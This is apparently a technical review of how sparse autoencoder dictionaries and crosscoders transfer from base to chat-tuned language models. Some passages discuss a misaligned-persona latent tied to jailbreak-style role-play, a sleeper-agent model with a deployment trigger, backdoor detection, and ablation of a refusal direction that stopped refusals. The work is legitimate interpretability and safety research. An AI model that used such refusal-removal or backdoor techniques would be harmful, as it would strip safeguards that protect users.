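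- In the chat model, it fired most strongly on offensive passages and on attempts to get around the model's safety rules. It responded especially to prompts that asked the assistant to play a character without restrictions.
- In the narrowly fine-tuned models, its average rise in activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one among those compared.

Its effects on behaviour also carried over. Adding the direction to the ordinary chat model produced malicious answers in the style of a comic villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Adding it also lowered the original model's loss on all the datasets of bad advice and raised it on almost all the datasets of good advice. Fine-tuning could therefore reduce the loss on bad advice just by making an existing direction more active, as feature drift predicts.

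This is the clearest example of a latent that stays recognisable after fine-tuning, but its meaning shifted somewhat. A label such as "quotations from immoral characters" suggests fiction or reported speech, whereas in a chat the latent can indicate how the assistant itself is behaving. Part of the shift may come from the different texts used, since Wang and colleagues examined the base model on web documents and the chat model on conversations. Running both models on both kinds of text would show how much was due to fine-tuning.

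The example is also weak evidence about typical latents. Wang and colleagues searched for latents that were more active after fine-tuning and strongly affected behaviour, then kept ten out of 2.1 million. This selection would have excluded any latent whose direction no longer had an effect in the chat model. Their fixed base dictionary also couldn't have included a latent for a direction that was new in the fine-tuned models. They note that their fine-tuning was brief and that longer training might require other tools.

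### Do descriptions still predict when a latent fires?

Large dictionaries have too many latents for people to label by hand, so researchers usually have a language model read the texts on which a latent fires most strongly and write a short description. A second model then uses the description to predict where the latent will fire, and the accuracy of those predictions is the description's score. The natural test of whether latents keep their meaning is to write descriptions from the base model's activations and score them on the chat model's, but no published study appears to have done this.

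Some studies reuse descriptions without checking them. Chopra retrieved existing descriptions for the latents that fine-tuning had disturbed most and had a language model sort them into categories such as safety, code and reasoning. Some of these latents seemed unrelated to the training task, which could mean that fine-tuning has wide side effects. But the descriptions came from the model before this training, and some latents might have looked relevant if they had been described by what they did afterwards.

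A useful test would have to count two kinds of error separately. In a hypothetical example, fine-tuning gives a latent a new role without removing its old one.

| | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that fit the description | 100 | 100 |
| Fitting tokens on which the latent fires | 80 | 80 |
| Other tokens on which it fires | 20 | 120 |
| Share of firings that fit the description | 80% | 40% |
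| Share of fitting tokens that it detects | 80% | 80% |

In the chat model, the latent still detects what its label describes as reliably as before, but the label is wrong for most of its firings. A test on the old type of text could miss this problem if the extra firings occurred only in conversations.

Even without fine-tuning, a latent may fail to fire on text that fits its description. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures this without relying on descriptions. It has a language model write new texts that resemble the ones on which a latent fires, then checks how reliably the latent fires on them. Running a base and a chat model on the same generated texts would show whether fine-tuning makes a latent fire less reliably. This comparison wouldn't reveal any new roles the latent takes on after fine-tuning, so the test would also need a sample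 of the latent's firings in the chat model's own conversations.

The scoring method has to stay fixed as well. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues varied how language models write and score descriptions, using two models and four kinds of score. The scores depended heavily on these choices, so comparing a base model's score from one paper with a chat model's score from another would reveal little about fine-tuning.

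Averaging over all latents could also hide the ones that matter most. Bolik and colleagues added an adjective and found that the latents that switched off had slightly lower description scores than those that stayed active. If the same holds for fine-tuning, the latents whose behaviour changes most will tend to have had less reliable labels from the start.

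## Does successful transfer show that fine-tuning changed little?

A base dictionary that works on a chat model does not show that fine-tuning changed the model little. A dictionary usually transfers when the activations have changed only slightly, but it can also transfer after a large change, or after a small one that transforms the model's behaviour. Transfer does show that the two models still use the same coordinate system. To find out what fine-tuning changed, researchers have trained dictionaries to compare the two models directly.

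### A small change is enough, but not required

Write the chat model's activation as the base model's activation plus a difference, $x_c = x_b + \delta$, and let $g(x)$ be the base dictionary's reconstruction of $x$. The dictionary's error on the chat model is then a sum of three vectors:

$$x_c - g(x_c) = \big(x_b - g(x_b)\big) + \delta + \big(g(x_b) - g(x_c)\big)$$

By the triangle inequality, a sum of vectors is never longer than their lengths added together, so

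$$\|x_c - g(x_c)\| \;\le\; \|x_b - g(x_b)\| + \|\delta\| + \|g(x_c) - g(x_b)\|$$

The first term on the right is the dictionary's error on its own model. The second is the size of the change, and the third is how far the reconstruction moves in response. If the reconstruction never moves more than $L$ times as far as the input, the last two terms add up to at most $(1+L)\,\|\delta\|$, so a small enough change guarantees good transfer.

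In practice, $L$ can be large, and TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries have no fixed $L$ because their latents switch on and off abruptly. A dictionary can therefore fail even when the activation changes by a small fraction of its size. On outlier tokens, for example, slightly rotating a very long activation vector may be enough to make thousands of latents fire.

The inequality sets only an upper limit on the error, so a large change need not cause a large error. Suppose $d_1$ and $d_2$ are two perpendicular directions of length 1 in the base dictionary, and that on some token the base model's activation is $10\,d_1$ and the chat model's is $10\,d_2$. The dictionary can reconstruct both activations perfectly, although the distance between them is about 14, more than the length of either.

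A good score on the chat model therefore has three possible explanations.

| What fine-tuning did to the activations | Distance between the models' activations | Base dictionary's error | Latents that fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely moved them | Small | Hardly changes | Mostly the same |
| Moved them along directions the dictionary has | Can be large | Hardly changes | Different ones, or the same ones at different strengths |
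| Moved them along missing directions, but too little to affect the averages | Small on average, possibly large on a few tokens | Rises mainly on the affected tokens | Mostly the same |

In practice, a direction is missing from a dictionary if the encoder can't find a few latents that together reproduce it. The limit to a few matters because a dictionary has many more directions than the residual stream has dimensions, so one can usually build any vector by combining enough of them.

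All three explanations may hold within a single model. Galichin and colleagues found a cosine similarity below 0.9 on 13 to 17% of tokens. If the two vectors are equally long, the squared size of the change on those tokens is at least 20% of the activation's squared length, and the change is smaller on the rest.

When fine-tuning changes the activations very little, we can't tell from reconstruction quality whether the dictionary captured the change. When Chopra trained Gemma 3 1B to judge whether one sentence implies another, the squared change in the layer 7 activations was only about 0.8% of their squared length, so a dictionary could miss all of it and still score almost as well as before.

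Chopra also split the differences between the two sets of activations into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the variation each explains. Across the four training tasks, a single direction explained 68 to 89% of the variation at layer 7, early in the network. At layer 22, the largest share explained by any direction Chopra singled out was 17 to 33%. Chopra used all token positions, however, so a few outlier activations could account for some of the concentration at layer 7.

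### A small direction that controls a behaviour

A good average can hide a change that affects the model's behavior, as an invented example shows. Suppose a chat model's activations have a total variance of 1,000, and fine-tuning has added one new direction. The activation's component along this direction is 10 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest, so its variance is about 1, or 0.1% of the total. The model refuses a request whenever this component is above 5.

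The native dictionary reconstructs this direction perfectly and has an average squared error of 250. The base dictionary is identical except that it always returns 0 along the new direction. This adds an error of $10^2 = 100$ on 1% of tokens, or 1 on average:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{native}} = \frac{250}{1000} = 0.250 \qquad\qquad \text{FVU}_{\text{base}} = \frac{251}{1000} = 0.251$$

With the base dictionary spliced in, the model never refuses, yet the unexplained variance rises by only 0.001, which would change the last digit by one in Kissane and colleagues' tables. The problem may not be visible in the loss either. If the missing direction raises the loss by 5 on the one token in 1,000 where the model begins a refusal, the average loss rises by 0.005, too little to show reliably in figures with two decimals.

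Measuring the error only on the 1% of tokens where the direction is active would expose the failure, because the squared error there rises from about 250 to 350, or by 40%. Counting refusals of harmful requests would expose it even more clearly.

Something similar seems to happen in real models. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) studied models fine-tuned for one narrow purpose, such as believing a false fact or hiding a secret word. They argue that the features behind such behaviours contribute little to the reconstruction error, so ordinary crosscoders use their capacity for other features. Their modified crosscoder typically explained within one or two percentage points as much of the variance as the ordinary one. But they report that it found latents that controlled the trained behaviours, while existing versions found none with comparable effects.

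A dictionary can also change a model's behaviour a great deal without removing an important direction. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) studies a model trained with reinforcement learning to call software tools. Replacing the model's activations with a crosscoder's reconstructions raised its tool-correctness score from 19% to 50%, averaged over 48 crosscoders. The same replacement raised the base model's score only from 0% to 7%. An imperfect reconstruction can make a model better or worse at a task, and the average error doesn't show which.

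### Transfer shows that the models share a coordinate system

When a base dictionary works on a chat model without adjustment, the chat model must still use most of the dictionary's directions. Fine-tuning has preserved the coordinate system, which separately trained models don't necessarily share.

Moving a dictionary between such models takes a translation step, which researchers call model stitching. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned maps between models of different sizes from the same family. Each map multiplies an activation by a matrix and adds a fixed vector. One map, $T_\uparrow$, goes from the small model to the large one, and another, $T_\downarrow$, goes back. To use the small model's dictionary $g$ on an activation $x$ of the large model, they calculated

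$$\hat{x} = T_\uparrow\big(g(T_\downarrow(x))\big)$$

Transfer from base to chat is the special case in which both maps leave the vector unchanged.

The learned maps worked, but quality clearly dropped. Chen and colleagues passed activations from Gemma 2 2B through $T_\uparrow$ and ran the later layers of Gemma 2 9B on the result. The loss was 3.28, compared with 2.36 for the 9B model alone. In the other direction, it was 2.73, compared with 2.52 for the 2B model alone. The dictionary they moved from the 2B to the 9B model apparently left 42% of the variance unexplained, twice as much as one trained on the 9B model. This is partly because the 2B model has fewer dimensions, so its dictionary can read and write only part of the 9B model's space.

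The difference in size also limits the comparison with fine-tuning. These models need a map just to give their vectors the same number of dimensions, so the experiment doesn't show how badly an unadjusted dictionary would do on a separately trained model of equal size. The reason to expect failure there is still Elhage and colleagues' rotation argument.

Other evidence also suggests that base and chat models share a coordinate system. The research post *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* describes an experiment that gradually replaced layers of the base Gemma 2 2B model with those of its chat version. The behaviour changed smoothly, and the mixed model began to follow instructions when half the layers had been replaced. When asked who had trained it, it answered "ChatGPT by OpenAI" in the early stages and correctly named Google only after the replacement had reached layers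 20 to 25. Layers from the two models could hardly work together like this if they used different directions for the same content.

A sparse dictionary can transfer successfully even if fine-tuning greatly changed what the model computes, because the same dictionary features can describe different activations in the two models.

### How crosscoders identify chat-only latents

Crosscoders look for the differences directly. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced them at Anthropic. "Model diffing" means comparing the internals of two models, usually before and after fine-tuning. A crosscoder reads both models' activations on the same token and produces one list of latent activations $f_j$. Each latent has two decoder directions, one per model:

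$$\hat{x}_b = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\,b} + \text{const} \qquad\qquad \hat{x}_c = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\,c} + \text{const}$$

The original version trains on both reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty (an "L1" penalty) that includes the lengths of the decoder directions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x_b - \hat{x}_b\|^2 + \|x_c - \hat{x}_c\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left(\|d_j^{\,b}\| + \|d_j^{\,c}\|\right)$$

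If a concept exists only in the chat model, a base direction for it would increase the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so training should shrink that direction to zero. Researchers therefore compare the two lengths:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\,c}\| - \|d_j^{\,b}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\,c}\|,\,\|d_j^{\,b}\|)}\right)$$

A $\Delta_j$ of 0.5 means the base and chat directions are equally long, and a $\Delta_j$ of 1 means the base direction has zero length. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) classifies a latent as chat-only if $\Delta_j$ is at least 0.9, so the base direction can be up to a fifth as long as the chat direction.

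A crosscoder learns separate directions for each model, so it doesn't require the models to share a coordinate system. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies the method to models with different architectures, where an ordinary dictionary could not transfer.

### Why most chat-only latents were artifacts

Minder and colleagues found two ways the penalty can make a latent look chat-only even though the base model has the concept too.

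Complete shrinkage occurs when training reduces a latent's decoder length for the base model to zero, even though the base model has the concept weakly. Suppose the latent has an activation of 1 and the concept has strength $s$ in one model. Minimising $(s-m)^2 + \lambda m$ over the decoder length $m$ gives $m = s - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 1$, a concept with strength 5 in the chat model gets a decoder length of 4.5 for that model. If its strength in the base model is 0.4, its decoder length for the base model is 0. The latent then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has the concept at 8% of its strength in the chat model.

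In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a base-only latent and a chat-only latent. Suppose a shared latent has a direction of length 1 for each model and an activation of $\alpha$. Its penalty is $\alpha(1+1) = 2\alpha$. Two separate latents with the same activation have a total penalty of $\alpha(1+0) + \alpha(0+1) = 2\alpha$, so the loss does not favor the shared version.

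To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues measured how strongly each supposed chat-only direction is present in each model's activations. For model $m$, they found the multiple of the latent's contribution that best fits the activations:

$$\beta_j^{\,m} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_{\text{tokens}} \left\|\beta\, f_j\, d_j^{\,c} - x_m\right\|^2 \qquad\qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\,b}}{\beta_j^{\,c}}$$

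In a simple case, $\beta$ is the concept's strength multiplied by the probability that it is present when the latent fires. A ratio $\nu$ near 0 means that the base model lacks the concept on those tokens, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. Minder and colleagues, who call this method Latent Scaling, also applied it separately to the crosscoder's errors to detect shrinkage and to its reconstructions to detect decoupling.

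To fix this, they replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the largest latent activations across a whole batch of tokens. BatchTopK puts no direct pressure on decoder lengths, and it favours one shared latent over two separate ones because the shared latent takes only one place. They trained both kinds of crosscoder on five pairs of models and counted a fine-tuned-only latent as false if its ratio was above 0.6.

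| Fine-tuned model | L1: fine-tuned-only latents | Of these, false | BatchTopK: fine-tuned-only latents | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama-3.2-1B chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Medical version of Gemma 2 2B chat | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning model with further reinforcement learning (Qwen, 1.5B) | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

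The Gemma crosscoders have 73,728 latents, so the share classified as chat-only falls from 4.3% to 0.2%. In the BatchTopK version, 85% of latents have similar lengths in both models. The two directions of a shared latent also usually agree, with a cosine similarity above 0.9 for 61% of shared latents with BatchTopK and 90% with the L1 penalty. This is further evidence of a common coordinate system, although Minder and colleagues initialized each pair of directions with the same values, which makes agreement more likely.

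The count of 134 depends on the cut-off for decoder lengths and does not cover everything that chat tuning changed. Under Latent Scaling, 301 latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder have a ratio below 0.2 and 979 have one below 0.4, compared with 13 and 201 in the L1 version. So the BatchTopK crosscoder has fewer chat-only latents by decoder length, but more latents that really are much stronger in the chat model.

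Crosscoders also tend to miss differences between models. A latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so training favors it over one that reduces the error by 1.0 in the chat model alone. The zeros for the medical and reasoning models therefore don't mean that fine-tuning added nothing to them.

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic examined this competition for latents in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. In their L1 crosscoders, latents exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. With artificial data, they reproduced the difference in firing rates when the crosscoder had 1,024 latents for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 latents for 450. When a crosscoder has too few latents, an exclusive one apparently has to cover several features to be worth keeping.

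Mishra-Sharma and colleagues then reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features and penalised their activity less. This made most of the exclusive latents interpretable. In one test, they compared an ordinary assistant with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat a hostile phrase when its input contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the interpretable exclusive latents concerned the tag or the phrase. They present these results as preliminary and caution that such latents may reflect superficial differences in representation rather than differences in how the models compute.

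### Where the chat-specific latents fire

About 40% of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B fire mainly on template tokens. Others fire on harmful requests, false statements by the user, or requests for answers of a certain length. One fires strongly when a user asks the model when it was scared, but much less when the user asks when people are scared.

The training text may affect whether a crosscoder finds chat-only latents. Minder and colleagues also examined a smaller L1 crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained on the same models without the chat template. Only 1.6% of its latents were chat-only, compared with 4.3% in Minder and colleagues' own L1 crosscoder. They suggest that the missing template and the smaller dictionary could both explain the difference.

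To test whether these latents affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's own predictions. They then added latents' chat directions to the base activations and measured how much the divergence fell. For the first nine response tokens they tested, adding all the latents removed 78% of the divergence. Of the 3,176 latents with the highest $\Delta_j$, adding the more chat-specific half removed 50%, while adding the other half removed only 6%. So about 2% of the dictionary accounts for much of the difference in how the two models begin an answer.

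Using the chat model's activations only at template tokens, and the base model's everywhere else, worked as well as or slightly better than adding the more chat-specific half of those latents.

The crosscoder captured less of the difference between the models over full responses. Adding all its latents removed 59% of the divergence, but adding only the part of the difference that it failed to reconstruct removed slightly more. Much of what distinguishes the chat model is outside the dictionary, so we can't tell by counting latents whether it involves new features or ones the base model already had.

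### Dictionaries trained on the difference

A simpler method is to train a dictionary on $\delta = x_c - x_b$, so that it doesn't have to represent what the models have in common. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) does this with an ordinary ReLU dictionary.

*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* compares this method with crosscoders on Gemma 2 2B. The difference dictionary's reconstruction removed 88% of the divergence between the hybrid and the chat model, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. The part of the difference that the dictionary failed to reconstruct removed only 30%. Even a version with 2,304 latents, one per dimension of the residual stream, removed 82%.

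The difference dictionary explained 82% of the variance in the differences, while a dictionary trained on the chat model explained 91% of the variance in its activations. The post takes the lower explained variance, together with better behaviour, as a hint that part of $\delta$ is noise with no effect on behaviour. But the two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that the difference dictionary is less accurate. If some of $\delta$ is noise, its total size is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning changed, whether or not a base dictionary can represent it.

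Kassem and colleagues combined the two methods. They added a loss term that trains their crosscoder to predict $\delta$ using only latents outside a reserved shared group. They also trained it on both models' answers to the same prompts, to include text on which the models differ.

A difference dictionary alone can't show whether a direction is new. If fine-tuning makes an existing direction three times as strong, $\delta$ contains that direction, and the dictionary may learn a latent for it just as it would for a new one.

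### Narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces

The average difference alone sometimes reveals what a model was trained on. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow data, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged $\delta$ at each of the first five tokens. Adding this average to the fine-tuned model's activations made the model write text resembling its training data, even in response to unrelated prompts.

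They gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out the purpose of the training. It identified the general purpose for 91% of the models after at most five further exchanges with the models. An agent without the results did so for 39% after up to 50 exchanges.

The difference between the two models' activations is largely a constant offset, present even on text unrelated to the training. It could therefore be small compared with the activations, and hardly affect a base dictionary's score, while still revealing the subject of the training. The researchers attribute the offset to overfitting, because every training example shares the same theme. Removing it made the models worse at predicting their training data, and made two of the three models tested better at predicting ordinary text.

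Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces considerably, and ordinary chat tuning left few or none. Narrow fine-tuning is therefore an unreliable guide to what happens in chat models. But chat tuning could still change a lot without leaving a readable average. If it strengthens a direction in some contexts and weakens it in others, the changes cancel out in the average.

### Old features or new ones?

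Lieberum and colleagues speculated that chat tuning mostly reweights old features and adds some new ones that have little effect on next-token prediction. Galichin and colleagues hold that it mainly changes when existing features activate. The two views agree about most of the dictionary, and the crosscoder results support them there. They differ on how to explain the small remainder, for which "new" can mean several things:

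- The chat model uses a direction that the base model never uses on any text.
- The chat model uses an old direction in a context where the base model doesn't.
- The chat model regularly combines several old directions that the base model seldom combines.

Only a direction that the base model never uses would contradict a strict version of feature drift. But a chat-specific latent could have a direction that the base model uses on other tokens, because Latent Scaling measures only whether the base activation contains the direction on the tokens where the latent fires. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish new latents from old ones with new activation patterns.

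Several results show that directions already present in the base model can look new after fine-tuning. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a base-only latent and a chat-only latent had nearly the same direction. In 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mostly in different contexts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found about as many latents exclusive to the base model as to the fine-tuned model, often with similar meanings, which would be odd if fine-tuning had mainly added features. They reproduced this symmetry with artificial data in which both models had the same features but often used them at different times.

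Other results are harder to explain by reuse alone. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, none of the chat-only latents had a close match (cosine similarity above 0.9) among the shared or base-only latents. This counts against the chat model simply using a single old direction in a new context, but it doesn't rule out new combinations of old directions. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* also reports finding chat-specific latents in a base dictionary but being unable to interpret them, and suggests that template tokens may have interfered or that the dictionary was too small. OpenAI's persona latent, however, did come from a base dictionary.

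The claim that new features have little effect on prediction may hold for the average loss, but the chat-specific latents strongly influence the first few tokens of an answer, which often determine whether a chat model helps or refuses. These latents may include directions that the base model already had but the chat model uses differently, so the result doesn't show that new directions have this influence.

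To tell these possibilities apart, researchers could search for the 134 chat-only directions in the base model, using a large, varied set of text that includes conversations in the chat template. Any direction that clearly appears there existed before fine-tuning. For the rest, they could test whether a few latents from a base dictionary reproduce the direction, and run the same test on shared latents for comparison. The answer would still depend partly on the dictionary's size, since a larger dictionary may have a single latent for what a smaller one represents as a combination.

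## Should one reuse, fine-tune or retrain the dictionary?

To study a chat model, someone with a dictionary for its base model can reuse that dictionary unchanged, fine-tune it on the chat model's activations, or train a new one from scratch. Reuse is often enough for following a few latents, provided they still work in the chat model. Fine-tuning is the better default for replacing activations throughout a text, because it takes little compute and repairs the failures on outlier tokens. Training from scratch makes most sense when fine-tuning fails or the base dictionary is poor.

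The costs and scores below come from the experiments by Kissane and colleagues on Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5-0.5B, tested on the Pile.

| Option | Training tokens | Explained variance compared with a native dictionary | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | None | 8 to 17 points lower on ordinary tokens, far worse on outliers | Directions that fine-tuning added, and concepts rare in the base dictionary's training text |
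| Fine-tune | 2.5 to 5 million | 2 to 4 points lower, outliers included | Concepts rare in the new text, and changes in what old latents mean |
| Retrain | 800 million (Mistral) | The standard of comparison | Concepts rare in its training text, and the link to the base dictionary's latents |

### Fine-tuning on a few million tokens

Kissane and colleagues continued training their Mistral-7B base dictionary on the chat model's activations, using 5 million tokens of the Pile. They raised the learning rate gradually to its original value over the first 5% of the run and lowered it to zero over the last 20%. They applied the sparsity penalty at full strength from the start. They cut the batch size from 4,096 tokens to 256 to get more updates per token. The dictionary received about 19,500 updates, a tenth as many as one trained from scratch, on 1/160 as much text. This was their first attempt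 for Mistral, and they did not tune the settings.

They also fine-tuned the Qwen base dictionary on 2.5 million activations. The results include outliers.

| Chat model | Dictionary | L0 | Squared error | Explained variance | Increase in loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Native | 101 | 1,054 | 69.4% | 0.08 | 99.01% |
| Mistral | Base, reused | 170 | 724,350 | 32.2% | 0.14 | 98.38% |
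| Mistral | Base, fine-tuned | 86 | 1,189 | 65.4% | 0.11 | 98.75% |
| Qwen | Native | 28 | 198 | 76.2% | 0.43 | 95.73% |
| Qwen | Base, reused | 46 | 67,934 | −160.2% | 0.70 | 93.08% |
| Qwen | Base, fine-tuned | 28 | 215 | 74.2% | 0.39 | 96.06% |

Fine-tuning removed the huge errors on outliers and also improved reconstruction of ordinary tokens. With outliers excluded, the reused dictionaries had squared errors of 1,327 on Mistral and 344 on Qwen. Fine-tuning closed about half of the remaining gap to the native dictionary in Mistral and almost nine tenths in Qwen. Part of this difference comes from sparsity. The reused Mistral dictionary activated 126 latents on ordinary tokens and became sparser with fine-tuning, while the Qwen dictionary went from 18 latents to 28.

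The fine-tuned Mistral dictionary has 13% more error than the native one but uses 15% fewer latents, so it may be just as good for its level of sparsity. In Qwen, where both dictionaries use 28 latents, the fine-tuned one has 9% more error but harms the model's predictions slightly less.

One Qwen result got worse with fine-tuning. With outliers excluded, the reused dictionary raised the loss by only 0.24, while the fine-tuned one raised it by 0.39, close to the native dictionary's 0.43. This would make sense if the reused dictionary's loss was low because it pulled the chat model's activations back towards those of the base model, since fine-tuning would remove that effect. This result is another reason not to choose a dictionary by its loss alone.

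The experiment has no control for the extra training itself. Smaller batches and a falling learning rate might have improved the dictionary even on the base model's activations. Kissane and colleagues did not test whether the fine-tuned latents were interpretable or whether their old labels still applied. They also did not fine-tune the dictionary for Gemma 1 2B, where reuse failed completely, so it is unclear whether a short run can repair a dictionary after such a large change in the weights.

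A short run is also likely to miss rare concepts. If a concept appears on one token in 100,000, then 5 million tokens contain about 50 examples, compared with 8,000 in 800 million tokens, and 50 is probably too few for a latent to specialise in the concept. Choosing text in which it appears on one token in 1,000 would supply 5,000 examples without lengthening the run.

Starting from an existing dictionary can save compute even when the two models aren't base and chat versions of the same model. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models with Model Stitching*, the conference version of their stitching paper, Chen and colleagues found that starting from a smaller model's dictionary can halve the compute needed to train one for a larger model. This saving is much smaller than in Mistral, as expected for models that don't share a coordinate system.

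### How Gemma Scope 2 made fine-tuning standard

Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, applies this approach to the whole Gemma 3 model family. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every dictionary trained on a base model has a version fine-tuned for the chat model. The suite covers every layer of the models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned the dictionaries on conversations, whereas Kissane and colleagues used pretraining text. They took user prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and generated the answers with the Gemma models.

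Initializing the chat model's dictionary from the base model's dictionary reportedly makes training converge faster and keeps sparsity more stable. It also makes the two dictionaries comparable, because latent 500 in the chat dictionary began as latent 500 in the base dictionary. Training from scratch provides no such pairing, because even two dictionaries trained on the same model and data can differ in most of their features.

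Fine-tuning the dictionary can change what a latent represents, even though its index stays the same. A quick check is to compute the cosine similarity between the latent's decoder directions before and after fine-tuning, and to do the same for its encoder rows. A low similarity means the latent needs a new label. A high similarity is weaker evidence that the old label still fits, because the chat model may activate the same direction in new contexts.

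McDougall and colleagues also justify the recipe by saying that moving a dictionary from the base model to the chat model usually preserves reconstruction quality and interpretability, and that few latents need to be resampled (reset during training). They cite the first transfer study by Kissane and colleagues, which measured reconstruction but not interpretability.

The technical paper does not compare the fine-tuned dictionaries with reused base dictionaries or with chat dictionaries trained from scratch, and it does not say how many tokens the fine-tuning used. Its evaluations use pretraining text unless otherwise noted, and its reconstruction scores exclude special tokens. A chat dictionary should have its largest advantage on conversations and template tokens, so these evaluations are a poor measure of what fine-tuning gained. The model card for one of the chat suites, Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*,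 recommends settings but gives no quality scores.

The weights of the base dictionary and its fine-tuned counterpart are both public, so anyone can now run half of the missing comparison by splicing each into the same chat model on new conversations. This would show how much fine-tuning the dictionary helps at each layer. For most work on behaviour, Google DeepMind recommends residual stream dictionaries with about 262,000 latents and an L0 of 30 to 60, from the layers at 25, 50, 65 and 85% of the model's depth.

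Fine-tuning can also target the model's predictions directly. After ordinary training, McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few of their dictionaries with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\,\beta\,\text{KL}}{1+\beta} \qquad\qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL}}$$

MSE is the reconstruction error, and KL is the divergence from the model's original predictions. The factor $\alpha$ scales the divergence to the same size as the reconstruction error, and training treats it as a constant. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight on the divergence, and the two terms count equally at $\beta = 1$. Adding the KL term while adapting a base dictionary to a chat model would penalise reconstructions that change the chat model's predictions, even when the change lowers the loss by making the model behave more like its base.

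### Why the training text can matter as much as the model

Retraining on the chat model doesn't help much if the training text lacks the behaviour of interest. The best evidence comes from *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, in which Kissane's group compared two dictionaries for the Qwen1.5-0.5B chat model, one trained on the Pile and the other on conversations. Both had 32,768 latents, 400 million training tokens and the same settings, and both texts were wrapped in Qwen's chat template.

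| Training text | Test text | L0 | Explained variance | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Conversations | 57 | 81.2% | 0.39 |
| The Pile | Conversations | 75 | 75.4% | 0.50 |
| The Pile | The Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 0.28 |
| Conversations | The Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 0.62 |

Each dictionary also used more latents on the unfamiliar kind of text than the matching dictionary did, so the mismatch does more harm than the gaps in explained variance show.

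The difference was more striking for refusal, where a single latent from the conversation dictionary reconstructed the refusal direction better than 32 from the Pile dictionary. To find the relevant latents, the group ranked each dictionary's latents by how differently they fired on harmful and harmless instructions, using 64 pairs.

The conversation dictionary's top three latents were also easier to understand than the Pile dictionary's top latents. Two fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal, and the third fired at the end of harmless requests. The Pile dictionary's top latent often fired at the end of the assistant's answers, and its second fired on newlines, often in text about chemistry.

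To test their effect on behaviour, the group chose the latent in each dictionary most similar to the refusal direction and removed its direction from the model's activations at every layer and token on 100 harmful instructions. Removing the conversation latent prevented refusals more effectively than removing the Pile latent, and slightly more so than removing the refusal direction itself. The group spot-checked the answers but did not measure whether the intervention damaged the model's other abilities.

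They suggest the cause is how often a concept appears in the training text. The Pile contains plenty of writing about harm but few harmful requests to an assistant, so a dictionary with 32,768 latents gains more from a general latent for harm than from a specific one for requests a model should refuse. Consistent with this, the Pile latent closest to the refusal direction fired around words such as "bomb" and "terrorists".

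For reconstructing the refusal direction, the training text mattered more than whether the dictionary came from the base or the chat model. But in the first transfer study, which measured average reconstruction on the same layer of the same model, a base dictionary left 71% more variance unexplained than the native one. The wrong text left only roughly a third more unexplained here, although the base dictionary in the transfer study also used fewer latents. So the model may matter more for reconstructing activations on average, while the text matters more for finding a particular concept.

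Choosing suitable text can also reduce the amount of training data needed. A dictionary trained on only the users' instructions, about 100 million tokens, reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile dictionary did with 400 million. But the study covers one small model, with one dictionary for each combination of model and text. Refusal is also a favourable case for conversational text because it depends on what users ask an assistant to do. The researchers had hoped that a dictionary trained once would work for any task, but now consider this much less likely. They propose either training much larger dictionaries on varied text or fine-tuning existing ones for each domain.

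### Keeping conversations separate

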